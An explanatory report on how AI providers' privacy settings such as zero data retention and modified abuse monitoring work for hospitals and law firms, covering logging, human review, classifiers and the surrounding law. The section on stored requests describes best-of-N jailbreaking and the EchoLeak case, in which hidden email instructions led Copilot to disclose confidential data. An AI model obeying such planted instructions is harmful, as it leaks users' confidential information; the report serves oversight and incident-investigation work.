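# Switching off AI monitoring for medical, legal and other confidential work: how privacy modes operate and what they do to safety oversight

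## What a provider normally records, and what the records are for

Most organisations that use large AI models do not run the models themselves. They send text over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company like Microsoft. A request is one prompt together with the model's answer. Providers commonly keep some or all requests for a few weeks and search them for serious misuse, using software and sometimes staff. This is called abuse monitoring. Customers with duties of confidentiality, such as hospitals, law firms and banks, often want the provider to store or read less, so providers offer a range of settings. People often call all of these settings "privacy mode", although they turn off quite different things. Several of them also remove evidence that the provider's staff need to notice when someone misuses a model or when the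 model itself goes wrong.

A hospital's software might gather the notes on a patient's stay, send them to a model and get back a one-page summary for the family doctor. This takes one long prompt and one answer. A law firm might load a client's contracts and emails into an AI assistant, which picks out the documents that matter to a dispute and occasionally looks something up in an outside database. The firm's assistant works in many steps and uses other companies' tools, so the client's documents could end up in more places.

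### The path of one request

When a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's notes, the hospital's software combines the notes with an instruction to summarise them and usually writes an entry in the hospital's own log. A log is a stored record of what went into a system and what came out, normally with a time and an identifier for the user or session. The hospital controls this log but may well pay an outside vendor to hold it. Anthropic lets customers export telemetry (technical traces of what an application did) to a service of their choice, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* notes that the data is then held under that service's own retention and access rules. OpenAI likewise lets business customers send their ChatGPT workspace logs to outside security and legal-discovery tools. A hospital can therefore persuade its provider to store nothing and still overlook patient notes held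 by a logging company.

The request is encrypted while it crosses the internet and has to be decrypted at the other end. For customers who choose US or EU processing, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to keep decryption inside the chosen region.

The next part of the system is the real-time classifier, a model that reads a text and scores how likely it is to belong to a category, such as instructions for writing malware. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, all built from Claude models and each checking for one kind of harm during the conversation. When a classifier detects a likely violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Microsoft filters prompts and answers in the same way on its Azure cloud, and its classifier models keep no copy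 of either. So the classifier processes every word of the patient's notes, but the text is kept only if another part of the system stores it.

That other part is the monitoring log, which differs between providers. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API, the interface through which customers' software calls the model, and the log may hold prompts, answers and classifier outputs. Google Cloud logs prompts to most of its own models only after a classifier detects suspicious activity. Microsoft looks for signs of abuse across a customer's traffic and may then select a sample of prompts and answers for review. With default settings, the hospital's routine summaries could stay in OpenAI's monitoring log for a month, while Google would normally have no reason to log them.

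Human reviewers, who are employees or contractors of the provider, read a small share of stored requests. At Microsoft, AI models review requests first, and a person steps in when the models' confidence is too low or they are unavailable. The reviewer retrieves individual requests by ID number from a secured workstation, after a team manager has approved the access. For its most capable models, Anthropic limits access to a small group of approved reviewers and records each access in a log they cannot alter, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. OpenAI gives access to authorised staff and specialised outside contractors, according to its enterprise privacy page as ConductAtlas captured it in July 2026.

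The law firm's assistant also sends data to connected tools. Many of these run on MCP servers, which use a shared standard (the Model Context Protocol) for linking models to outside data and services. If the assistant queries a case-law database, the query may include the client's name or the facts of the dispute. OpenAI leaves the retention of data that reaches an MCP server to the policy of the company that runs it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on how to track what AI agents do, notes that tool providers can study logs to prevent abuse of their services. It adds that these logs may give more insight into the tool's own effects than the logs of the company that deploys the agent, and treats the two as complementary. The tool provider's logs give a safety investigator a second source of evidence, but they also give the law firm a second copy of its client's information to worry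 about.

### Five settings under one name

"Privacy mode" can refer to storage, human review, real-time blocking, use for training, or sharing with third parties. These can vary separately, as they do in Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which customers reach models from several makers. *Data retention*, a document from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a range of modes. With "none", AWS writes no request to durable storage. With "default", AWS follows the model's own policy and may keep requests for safety purposes, without passing them to the model's maker. With "aws_review", AWS staff can read content where the model's maker requires human review. AWS also publishes a sample rule for organisations that can accept storage but not human review.

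A provider may keep content to monitor for abuse and, separately, to support features such as resuming a conversation or using an uploaded file. Developers can often switch off the storage for features with a single parameter, but AWS warns that some models may still keep the request for safety review, where the customer cannot retrieve it. The hospital's technicians could therefore see an empty history and wrongly conclude that no copy exists.

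A provider can stop human review but continue to store prompts and answers. Google logs prompts and answers for a restricted-risk category it calls Google Frontier Models, but Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review of those logs. Microsoft offers a setting called modified abuse monitoring, which requires its approval and ends both storage for monitoring and human review. AI models may still check prompts and answers as they pass through, and Microsoft can restrict a customer's access based on what the models detect.

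Real-time blocking usually continues when other monitoring is switched off. Anthropic offers some customers zero data retention (ZDR), which means it does not store prompts or answers after serving a request, with stated exceptions. Where Anthropic has temporarily extended ZDR to its most capable generally available models, the change affects only the storage and review of content. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers continue to apply to all traffic. Anthropic also keeps classifier results under ZDR. The model could therefore still refuse the law firm's request about a client's hacking charge under ZDR, and Anthropic would keep the classifier score after the text was gone.

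Training means using customers' content to develop future models. OpenAI's first listed commitment to business customers is not to do this by default, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* contains a similar promise. Such a promise is useful, but it doesn't change the other settings. A provider can keep it while storing thirty days of patient notes in a log and authorising staff to read the flagged ones.

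Sharing is harder to determine because the provider may be a different company from the model's maker. For example, several cloud companies offer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Bedrock, AWS stores the requests, does any human review itself and sends nothing to Anthropic. On Google's platform, Google Cloud tells customers they must enable sharing of the retained data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic tells them the data stays in Google's environment. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data within that environment. A law firm that has promised its client to disclose nothing to outsiders would still want the contract to specify whether the data is shared with Anthropic.

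### How long the records last

In 2026, providers usually keep content for 30 days, and longer if a classifier has flagged it. The table gives the defaults, before any special arrangement, and leaves out content that customers choose to save in a product. Its figures for Anthropic's ordinary API come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and those for OpenAI's models on Bedrock come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

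| Service | What the provider keeps for monitoring | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, answers, classifier outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, after a flag only | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from other makers | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
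| AWS Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged requests | Up to 30 days |
| AWS Bedrock, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic's retention page promises deletion within 30 days, while its developer documentation, *API and data retention*, says conversation content "is not retained by default" except for covered models. Those are the models Anthropic judges capable enough to need extra safeguards, and it keeps their conversation content for at least 30 days. The two statements are compatible if 30 days is only a maximum for everything else, but a hospital's understanding of the default would depend on which one it read.

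Some records last much longer than the text of a chat. Anthropic keeps the classifier scores of flagged chats for up to seven years and data attached to user feedback for five years. If a doctor presses "thumbs down" on a bad summary, the patient's details may be kept for five years instead of 30 days. Legal obligations can extend any of these periods.

### What safety staff do with stored requests

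The purpose providers stress most is finding misuse. Stored requests help because some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. Detecting the series takes cross-request monitoring, which links requests over time, because a single-request check keeps no memory of earlier requests and would find only one odd prompt. In one of its methods, Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to find, for example, an automated propaganda operation whose individual posts look harmless. Microsoft scores how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is and whether it looks deliberate, as repeated jailbreak attempts do.

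Investigators then work out what the person was doing and, where they can, who it was. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. The report is good evidence that these investigations catch real offenders. It is weaker evidence for the value of storing records, because leads also come from partner organisations and public sources (Anthropic, *Threat Intelligence*), and because nobody can count the operations that went unnoticed.

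Stored text also lets staff confirm a flag or clear it, so innocent customers can be worse off without it. The hospital's notes will sometimes describe a poisoning in detail, and the law firm's files may contain a fraudster's emails. Either could set off a classifier. A reviewer who can read the flagged request and those around it will quickly recognise a ward's discharge notes or a disclosure exercise, and correct the classification. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. It can suspend an account over confirmed abuse, though it usually gives the customer a chance to explain first. Under modified abuse monitoring, it may ask a flagged customer to accept human review again to lower the risk of suspension.

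The third use is investigating incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs: the prompts, any outside material the model took in, its written reasoning, its actions and outputs, and the times and identifiers that link them. The paper examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could work out roughly what had happened from public information, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as suspect and complied anyway. The right fix depends on which it was. The law firm's assistant is open to the same kind of attack because it also takes in emails from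 strangers. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete logs for a limited period and extend it when an investigation requires it. They accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible under ZDR, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least make some incidents, such as misuse, rarer among ZDR customers.

Finally, staff learn from the records how models fail and how people abuse them. When Anthropic's detection systems identify harmful outputs, it passes them to the teams that train its models, who may adjust the training or the standing instructions. This is similar to the "use for training" that business customers refuse, and contracts define which uses are allowed. OpenAI, for example, may use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but by default not to improve its services. How much staff can learn also depends on how detailed the records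 are. When Anthropic studied the techniques of people it had banned for malicious cyber activity, it could use only 832 of the accounts banned over the year, because only these had enough detail for a thorough assessment.

Providers are less likely to discover ordinary mistakes this way. A summary that leaves out a patient's drug allergy breaks no usage policy, so an abuse classifier isn't designed to flag it. The provider will probably learn of the omission only if the hospital reports it, and can examine the original request only if the report arrives before the log expires.

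## The confidentiality duties behind the requests

The main confidentiality laws let an outside company hold sensitive material, and let its staff read some of it, if a suitable contract is in place. Hospitals and law firms that want a provider to store nothing often say the law forbids it to keep or read what they send, which is mostly wrong. But the laws leave a good deal to judgment, and court decisions in 2025 and 2026 gave cautious customers some good reasons to prefer that no copy exist.

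### Patient data in the United States

The main US law on patient data is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Its privacy and security rules bind hospitals, most doctors and health insurers, along with the outside companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital may pass identifiable patient data to such a company only under a business associate agreement (BAA). This contract must set out what the company may do with the data, require it to protect the data and report breaches, and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the data if that is feasible. This implies that HIPAA allows the company to hold the data during the contract.

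A provider that stores nothing almost certainly needs a business associate agreement (BAA) too. US regulators exempt companies that only carry messages, such as the postal service, but an AI provider processes the text it receives. A hospital that relied on zero data retention without a BAA would therefore probably break the law. With a BAA, it could comply even if the provider stored prompts for 30 days.

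Anthropic takes this view in its documentation. Its "HIPAA readiness" arrangement combines a signed BAA with encryption, access controls and audit logging, and it tells organisations that handle patient data that "you do not also need ZDR". Its two-year limit on keeping flagged content applies under either arrangement. Anthropic also warns that the two cover different features. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can qualify for ZDR but fall outside the BAA. Anthropic is a vendor, not a regulator, but it has a reason to get this right because HIPAA makes companies in its position directly liable for some violations.

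HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule applies to human review. It requires hospitals and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to use and disclose no more patient data than they need for the purpose. The rule exempts disclosures to clinicians for treatment, so a hospital can send a family doctor a full summary. An AI company isn't a clinician, and the exemption doesn't obviously cover the notes sent to its model. The rule would allow the AI company's reviewers to open a flagged request but would count against letting them browse the rest of the ward's notes.

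Whether a provider's staff may look at patient data at all depends on the business associate agreement (BAA). HIPAA lets this contract permit the provider to use patient data for its own "proper management and administration". A provider could argue that this covers abuse monitoring, though a careful hospital would want the contract to mention it explicitly.

HIPAA also requires hospitals and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data. A log could meet this requirement by recording which account opened a patient's file and when it sent a request, without including any of the patient's notes. A hospital can therefore use zero data retention (ZDR) and still have an audit trail, as long as its own software keeps one.

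### What the legal profession requires

American lawyers have to consider two separate protections. The professional duty of confidentiality covers practically everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, and a lawyer who breaches it may face discipline. Attorney-client privilege is narrower. It is a rule of evidence that stops a court from compelling disclosure of confidential communications between client and lawyer made for legal advice. A client who loses privilege may have to hand the documents to an opponent.

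The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, says in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure, and should read a tool's terms and privacy policy to learn who can access what they enter. If the tool learns from its users' input, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering anything about the case, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-205 similarly distinguishes between tools that learn from what users enter and closed ones whose vendor's safeguards the lawyer has checked. Neither opinion requires ZDR. A firm could reasonably conclude that it has met the standard if it knows its provider keeps requests for 30 days, has a contract that limits who may read them, and has ruled out training on them.

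### Privilege in the 2026 rulings

The law on privilege is less settled. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude on his own initiative to work out a defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the conversations from his home. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff held that the government could read them. He considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to defeat the privilege claim. He added that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators.

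ZDR would have done little to help Heppner, although some customers cite this ruling as a reason for it. Agents took the documents from his home, not from Anthropic, and his lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. Only the finding on confidentiality bears on what a provider stores. In that finding, Rakoff also quoted an earlier ruling that users lack a substantial privacy interest in conversations the company "retains in the normal course of its business". A contract that ruled out training, disclosure and storage would remove most of the facts behind the finding. Rakoff also suggested that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent, which is encouraging for law firms. Companies whose ordinary staff put legal questions to a chatbot have more to worry about. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI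 Era* (2026) argued that the reasoning extends to some business-grade services, and recommended that counsel oversee any such use.

Heppner also lost on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, but other courts soon disagreed with Rakoff on this issue. On the day he announced his ruling, a magistrate judge in Detroit reached the opposite conclusion about a civil plaintiff's use of AI tools in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) discusses the two cases together. In March, Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), protected the AI materials of a man representing himself in an employment case. She explained that a party usually loses work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, or by making it much likelier that an adversary will get it. A prompt sent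 to an AI company is very unlikely to reach the other side unless someone obtains it through legal process. She also compared AI services with email, which people reasonably expect to be private even though it passes through Google's computers.

State courts followed in June. The Texas Business Court examined a company's withheld ChatGPT conversations in private and ruled that a non-lawyer's conversations could qualify as work product, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). A day later, in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), Justice Fischer quashed a subpoena that a self-represented defendant's opponents had served on OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs he had used to prepare his case. She found the Colorado reasoning persuasive. The defendant had to go to court to block the subpoena, and OpenAI would have had nothing to produce if it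 had not stored the records.

None of these rulings concerned a law firm using a model for a client under a business contract. Such a firm has stronger arguments than any of these litigants had, but it can't cite a ruling that directly addresses its situation.

### Conditions that judges impose directly

Some confidentiality demands come from judges. When opponents in a lawsuit exchange sensitive documents, a protective order usually governs what each side may do with them, and these orders increasingly mention AI. The law firm Fredrikson contrasts two approaches. In *Fiorito*, a July 2025 decision, a federal court in Minnesota banned generative AI platforms for the protected material, without distinguishing public chatbots from secure business services. Dominguez Braswell instead allowed AI tools if the contract bars the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model,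 bars disclosure to third parties except where the service depends on it, and gives the user a right to have the material deleted. The user must also keep written proof of these terms.

Her conditions leave room for abuse monitoring. The self-represented plaintiff had proposed wording that would have barred any service whose terms allow internal human review, but she rejected his draft as too limited and vague. The right to deletion also implies that the provider may store some data. However, she said in a footnote that sending documents to a provider that stores them in its own databases might already breach the case's earlier, general ban on disclosure. A provider that used flagged text to improve its model would clearly break the new terms.

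A December 2026 ruling in Kansas shows how a requirement to delete data can give customers a practical reason to want ZDR. The protective order between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case, required anyone planning to submit confidential material to an AI tool to first certify in writing that they could delete it from the tool. Tillman let Codex, an OpenAI agent running on his computer, work in a folder that held Airbnb's files, and argued that he had uploaded nothing. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that the magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access amounted to submitting the files. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and awarded Airbnb some of its costs. Tillman had told Airbnb that he could erase his own copies but could not "independently certify" what happened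 in the provider's retention and backup systems. Few customers could certify that, but a contract under which the provider keeps no copy would make the certificate much easier to sign.

### European data protection and professional secrecy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from a stricter rule. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or care provided under a duty of secrecy. A hospital may still send the data to an outside company that acts as its processor, handling the data on the hospital's documented instructions. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor secures the data, binds its staff to confidentiality, brings in other processors only with authorisation, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. These terms don't rule out a 30-day log, but the GDPR's general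 principles require a reason for keeping the data that long.

Abuse monitoring is harder to fit into this scheme because a processor is supposed to work for the customer's purposes. If the hospital instructs the provider to watch for misuse of the hospital's account, the provider can do so as a processor. But if the provider keeps patient notes to protect the public or its own systems, and decides for itself what to search for, Article 28 treats it as a controller, the party legally responsible for deciding why and how to use the data. It would then need its own legal basis and, for health data, its own exception under Article 9. The exception for medical care does not easily cover a search for hackers. Law firms face a related restriction in Article 10, which limits the processing of data about criminal convictions and offences.

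Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its own API and names the cloud company as the processor on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages. These labels help a customer work out whose contract to read, but responsibility under the GDPR depends on who actually makes the decisions. A provider could reply that detecting misuse is part of running a secure service and that the customer agreed to it in the contract. That is plausible for automated checks and short storage, but less so when the provider keeps flagged text for two years for its own investigations. The GDPR provides the most serious argument that the law itself forbids storage.

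National secrecy laws can add further conditions. In Germany, a lawyer or doctor who reveals a client's or patient's secret without authority commits a crime. A 2017 reform lets them give service companies access to secrets as far as the service requires. The federal code for lawyers demands a contract that binds the company to secrecy and lets its staff learn only what they need to perform the contract. Most German firms could probably justify sending documents to a model on this basis. They might well doubt whether it covers a reviewer abroad who reads a client's file to look for misuse.

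### The order to keep what OpenAI had promised to delete

The best practical argument for storing nothing came from a copyright case, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The New York Times and other news publishers, who are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete the evidence. In January 2025 the court refused their request that OpenAI keep everything. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete. She later clarified that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, but she kept it in force for the API.

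That mattered to hospitals and law firms because much of their software reaches OpenAI's models through the API. OpenAI's formal objection (2025) pointed out that health and legal-research companies build on the API, and that its business customers rely on its retention terms when dealing with their own customers. It added that API customers cannot select individual logs to delete, so the concern about users deleting evidence did not apply to them. It also argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted would be irrelevant to their claims. Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they were infringing copyright. A company that had promised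 a hospital deletion within 30 days might now be unable to keep that promise because of a lawsuit that involved neither of them.

The order did not affect ZDR customers. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI told them that it never retained their prompts or answers, so it had no data of theirs for the order to cover. The text of the order doesn't mention ZDR. Enterprise customers, by contrast, were exempt only because a judge clarified the order, which she could have refused to do. The software developer Simon Willison predicted that paying API customers might well switch to providers whose retention terms no court order had overridden.

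OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on September 26, 2025. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required it to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI limited access to a small legal and security team, which could use the data only to meet the company's legal obligations. The stored copies therefore left customers exposed and did not help anyone look for misuse.

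ZDR does not fully protect data from a court, however. Anthropic reserves the right to retain data under ZDR where the law requires it. A judge might order a provider to start storing a particular customer's requests, though that would capture only future ones.

### Duties to keep records

Customers also have legal reasons to keep records, which some overlook when they ask for everything to be deleted. A party that expects litigation in a US federal court must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic evidence. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team had used AI prompts to choose the documents she would read. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and therefore subject to disclosure, but nobody had kept a complete record of them. A law firm with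 ZDR can't ask its provider for a copy, so it needs to save such prompts itself. In finance, US securities rules require brokers to keep many business communications for at least three years, and a compliance officer would have to decide whether conversations with a model count.

The EU's AI Act will add logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that put them on the market, and the organisations that use them, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New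 application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products.

Even then, the logging articles may not apply to many of the customers who ask for ZDR. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage of patients and tools that help judges research the law. Writing a discharge summary or searching a law firm's documents probably falls outside the list, though software that supports diagnosis may count as a regulated product. For most listed uses, the Act also requires a log of events but not the full text of every prompt and answer. A hospital with a triage system could keep its own event log for six months and still have ZDR from the company that runs the model.

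### Law, contract and caution

A customer can fairly say that the law requires a written contract with the provider, proper security, limits on what staff may read, and deletion or return of the data when the contract ends. American lawyers can add that they need a client's consent before using a tool that learns from client material. Anyone under a protective order must follow its terms, which may prohibit any use of AI. Outside Europe, a general rule requiring the provider to delete a request as soon as it has answered is much harder to find. In Europe, the case against storage is strongest where a provider keeps health data for its own purposes.

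Many of the stricter demands come from contracts. Large companies often give their law firms written guidelines on handling information, and some of these prohibit storage by outside AI companies. A software company that serves hospitals may have promised them that no outside AI company will store their data. Such promises are binding, but the client or hospital that received one can waive it. If an AI provider requires data retention for a particular model, the law firm may have to ask each client for permission.

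The rest is caution, including much of the insistence that nobody at the provider should ever read a flagged request. This caution is reasonable, because a stored copy can leak, be subpoenaed or fall under a preservation order. But customers can weigh those risks against the benefits of monitoring. HIPAA does not prohibit storage, so a hospital's managers can accept 30 days of it if they think the provider's checks are worth it.

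## How monitoring is switched off for a customer

Most customers have to ask their provider to switch monitoring off. If the provider decides that a customer qualifies, it changes a setting on the customer's account. The main exceptions are at the cloud companies. Amazon Bedrock stores nothing by default for many of its models, and Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from most logging. The table leaves out the most capable models, such as Anthropic's covered models, which have a 30-day rule.

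| Arrangement | Who can get it | Unit it covers | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR | API customers that OpenAI approves | Organisation or project | Content in monitoring logs; storage of conversations by the main endpoints | Single-request checks; image scans |
| OpenAI, modified abuse monitoring | API customers that OpenAI approves | Organisation or project | Content in monitoring logs | Single-request checks; image scans; storage for features |
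| Anthropic, ZDR | Commercial customers that Anthropic approves | Organisation, except workspaces that opt out | Storage of prompts and answers | Classifiers and their results; storage of flagged content |
| Microsoft Azure, modified abuse monitoring | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Azure subscription | Storage for monitoring; human review | Filters; automated review |
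| AWS Bedrock, mode "none" | Anyone, if the model allows it; otherwise by approval | Account in one Region, or a project | Durable storage of requests | Automated abuse detection |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Customers with a master agreement | Use under that agreement | Prompt logging; human review | Automated classifiers |

### Who qualifies

OpenAI requires prior approval for both of its settings, and its sales team handles enquiries. Anthropic also directs applicants to its sales team. Neither company's developer documentation gives precise eligibility criteria.

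Microsoft limits modified abuse monitoring on Azure to customers who meet its criteria, under a category it calls Limited Access. It offers the setting to customers who handle highly confidential data, or who have no right to let Microsoft store and read what they send. Applicants must also be managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and Microsoft may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. A lawyer who practises alone probably has no account team, despite having the same duty of confidentiality as a large firm.

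Even finding the right application can be difficult. In *How can I get a zero data retention agreement*, Lesson (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how a platform that processes property appraisals could get ZDR. A Microsoft moderator replied that there was no self-service plan and no way to go below the standard retention period. But two days later a volunteer moderator pointed to modified abuse monitoring, which ends storage for monitoring, according to Microsoft's documentation.

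At Google Cloud, exemption from prompt logging depends on the contract. A hospital group with a master agreement is exempt for most Google models without applying, but a small clinic that accepted the standard online terms is not. In August 2026 Google still let customers like the clinic request an exemption through a form, but by November it had removed the form from its documentation on abuse monitoring.

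Google also sells access to its Gemini models through the Gemini Developer API, a simpler service for developers. Its documentation mentions ZDR, but customers in the forum thread *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API* could not find out how to apply. They included a professional firm with confidential client documents and a company that helps teachers assess pupils' handwritten essays. The public reply linked to the same documentation and recommended Google's enterprise platform. A forum representative also contacted some of the customers privately, so a few may have obtained ZDR.

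Favouring large customers makes some sense for safety. A provider with an account manager for a hospital group knows who the customer is and whom to call if a classifier starts flagging the group's traffic. The argument is weaker when the customer is a software company that resells access, because the provider may know nothing about the thousands of people who use the software.

Some customers have to reduce monitoring to get something else they need. In January, OpenAI (2026) began requiring customers who use its API for US patient data to have ZDR or modified abuse monitoring. HIPAA does not require this, and Anthropic does not ask for it on its main API. Anthropic does have a similar condition for Claude Code, its programming agent. If a hospital's developers use it with an ordinary API key, the business associate agreement (BAA) applies only when their organisation has ZDR. OpenAI also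 requires customers who want their data stored in Europe, Japan or any other region outside the US to use one of its reduced-monitoring arrangements, even if storage location is their only concern.

### What the customer promises

When a provider stops looking at content, it generally expects the customer to take over some of that work. Customers with either of OpenAI's settings are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation or reporting that the law requires. AWS holds Bedrock customers responsible for what their end users send. If AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the account holder with questions and can suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

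Microsoft asks for a more formal commitment. *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form* (Eight, 2025) quotes the application for modified abuse monitoring as of June 2025. Applicants had to promise "systems and measures" to keep their use within Microsoft's code of conduct. They also had to tick a box reading "I acknowledge that I understand the risks of turning off abuse monitoring." Eight wanted to avoid having data stored for 30 days but did not know which systems or risks Microsoft meant.

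A Microsoft moderator answered that the company should filter harmful content, keep detailed logs of prompts and answers, restrict access, train its staff and have a plan for incidents. The main risk was that misuse would go undetected and expose the company to legal claims and damage to its reputation. The moderator also told Eight that opting out disables Microsoft's automated tools along with its human reviewers. That overstated the change, because Microsoft's documentation allows automated review to continue.

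The advice to keep detailed logs also conflicts with a reply seven months later, in which another Microsoft moderator told Lesson to keep prompts and answers out of application logs altogether. A customer could easily follow both threads in good faith, although forum replies are not contract terms. If the customer signed the form and then kept no logs, neither it nor Microsoft would have any text to search after an incident. Microsoft would also struggle to tell whether the customer was keeping its promise, because Microsoft would have given up the records that might show this.

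Google Cloud instead requires formal consent to logging. It logs every prompt and answer for the models it calls "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT models, and the customer must accept an addendum before using them. Someone must accept it once for each project and confirm that they have the authority to bind their organisation. Administrators can withhold the permission needed to accept it, so that a single developer cannot commit the whole organisation to logging. A project can avoid the addendum if the model's maker offers ZDR and approves it, but Google does not guarantee approval.

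### Where the setting applies

A hospital may have several accounts with one provider, and ZDR on one does not necessarily cover the others. OpenAI lets an approved customer choose a setting for its whole organisation and change it for individual projects, which are subdivisions of the account. Each project can inherit the organisation's setting, use ZDR or modified abuse monitoring, or be set to "None", which restores ordinary monitoring. A law firm could keep ZDR for client work and leave monitoring on for its marketing department. This seems better than switching off monitoring for the whole firm when only some of its work is confidential.

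Anthropic grants ZDR to one organisation at a time, and a new organisation under the same account does not get it automatically. An organisation's administrators can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace (Anthropic's equivalent of a project), which gives that workspace access to covered models while the others keep ZDR. They can't do this for the default workspace, which always follows the organisation's setting.

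Anthropic offers separate ZDR for Claude Code on its Enterprise plan, but it covers only sessions signed in to the right organisation. If a hospital's programmer signs in with a personal account, ZDR doesn't cover the session, even on a hospital laptop. Anthropic provides a setting that forces developers to log in through their employer's organisation.

Bedrock's retention setting applies to only one AWS Region, a geographical group of data centres. If a hospital selects "none" in Virginia and its software later sends requests to Oregon, each model's own default applies there. A project's setting also overrides the account's, so one team could permit storage that the hospital's account forbids. Administrators can prevent this with an organisation-wide rule that rejects any setting except "none". If a request under "none" goes to a model that requires retention, Bedrock refuses it, which is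 safer than storing it without telling anyone.

Approved Microsoft customers can check that storage for monitoring is off by looking in the properties of their Azure resource for an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". Microsoft shows this entry only when the storage is off, so a technician who can't find it should assume that storage is still on. The check confirms the setting but doesn't let the customer inspect Microsoft's storage, so the customer has to rely on the contract and outside audits for assurance about what is stored.

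### What stops and what continues

OpenAI and Microsoft use the name "modified abuse monitoring" for different settings, which customers could easily confuse. OpenAI's version keeps prompts and answers out of the monitoring logs but leaves every API feature working, including those that store text. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for conversations, keeps each conversation for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. A law firm with modified abuse monitoring could therefore still leave a month of client documents on OpenAI's servers, outside the logs that OpenAI uses to look for misuse. The firm would bear much of the privacy risk of storage without the safety benefit. Zero data retention (ZDR) prevents this for ordinary conversations, because OpenAI treats the storage option as off even if the developer's software requests storage.

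On Azure, the setting ends both storage for monitoring and human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. Microsoft still notifies customers when it detects possible abuse, and advises them to be ready to respond so that their service is not interrupted. If an automated reviewer wrongly flags a toxicology ward's notes as possible abuse, Microsoft's staff have no stored copy to check, so the hospital has to explain, which is much easier if it has kept its own log.

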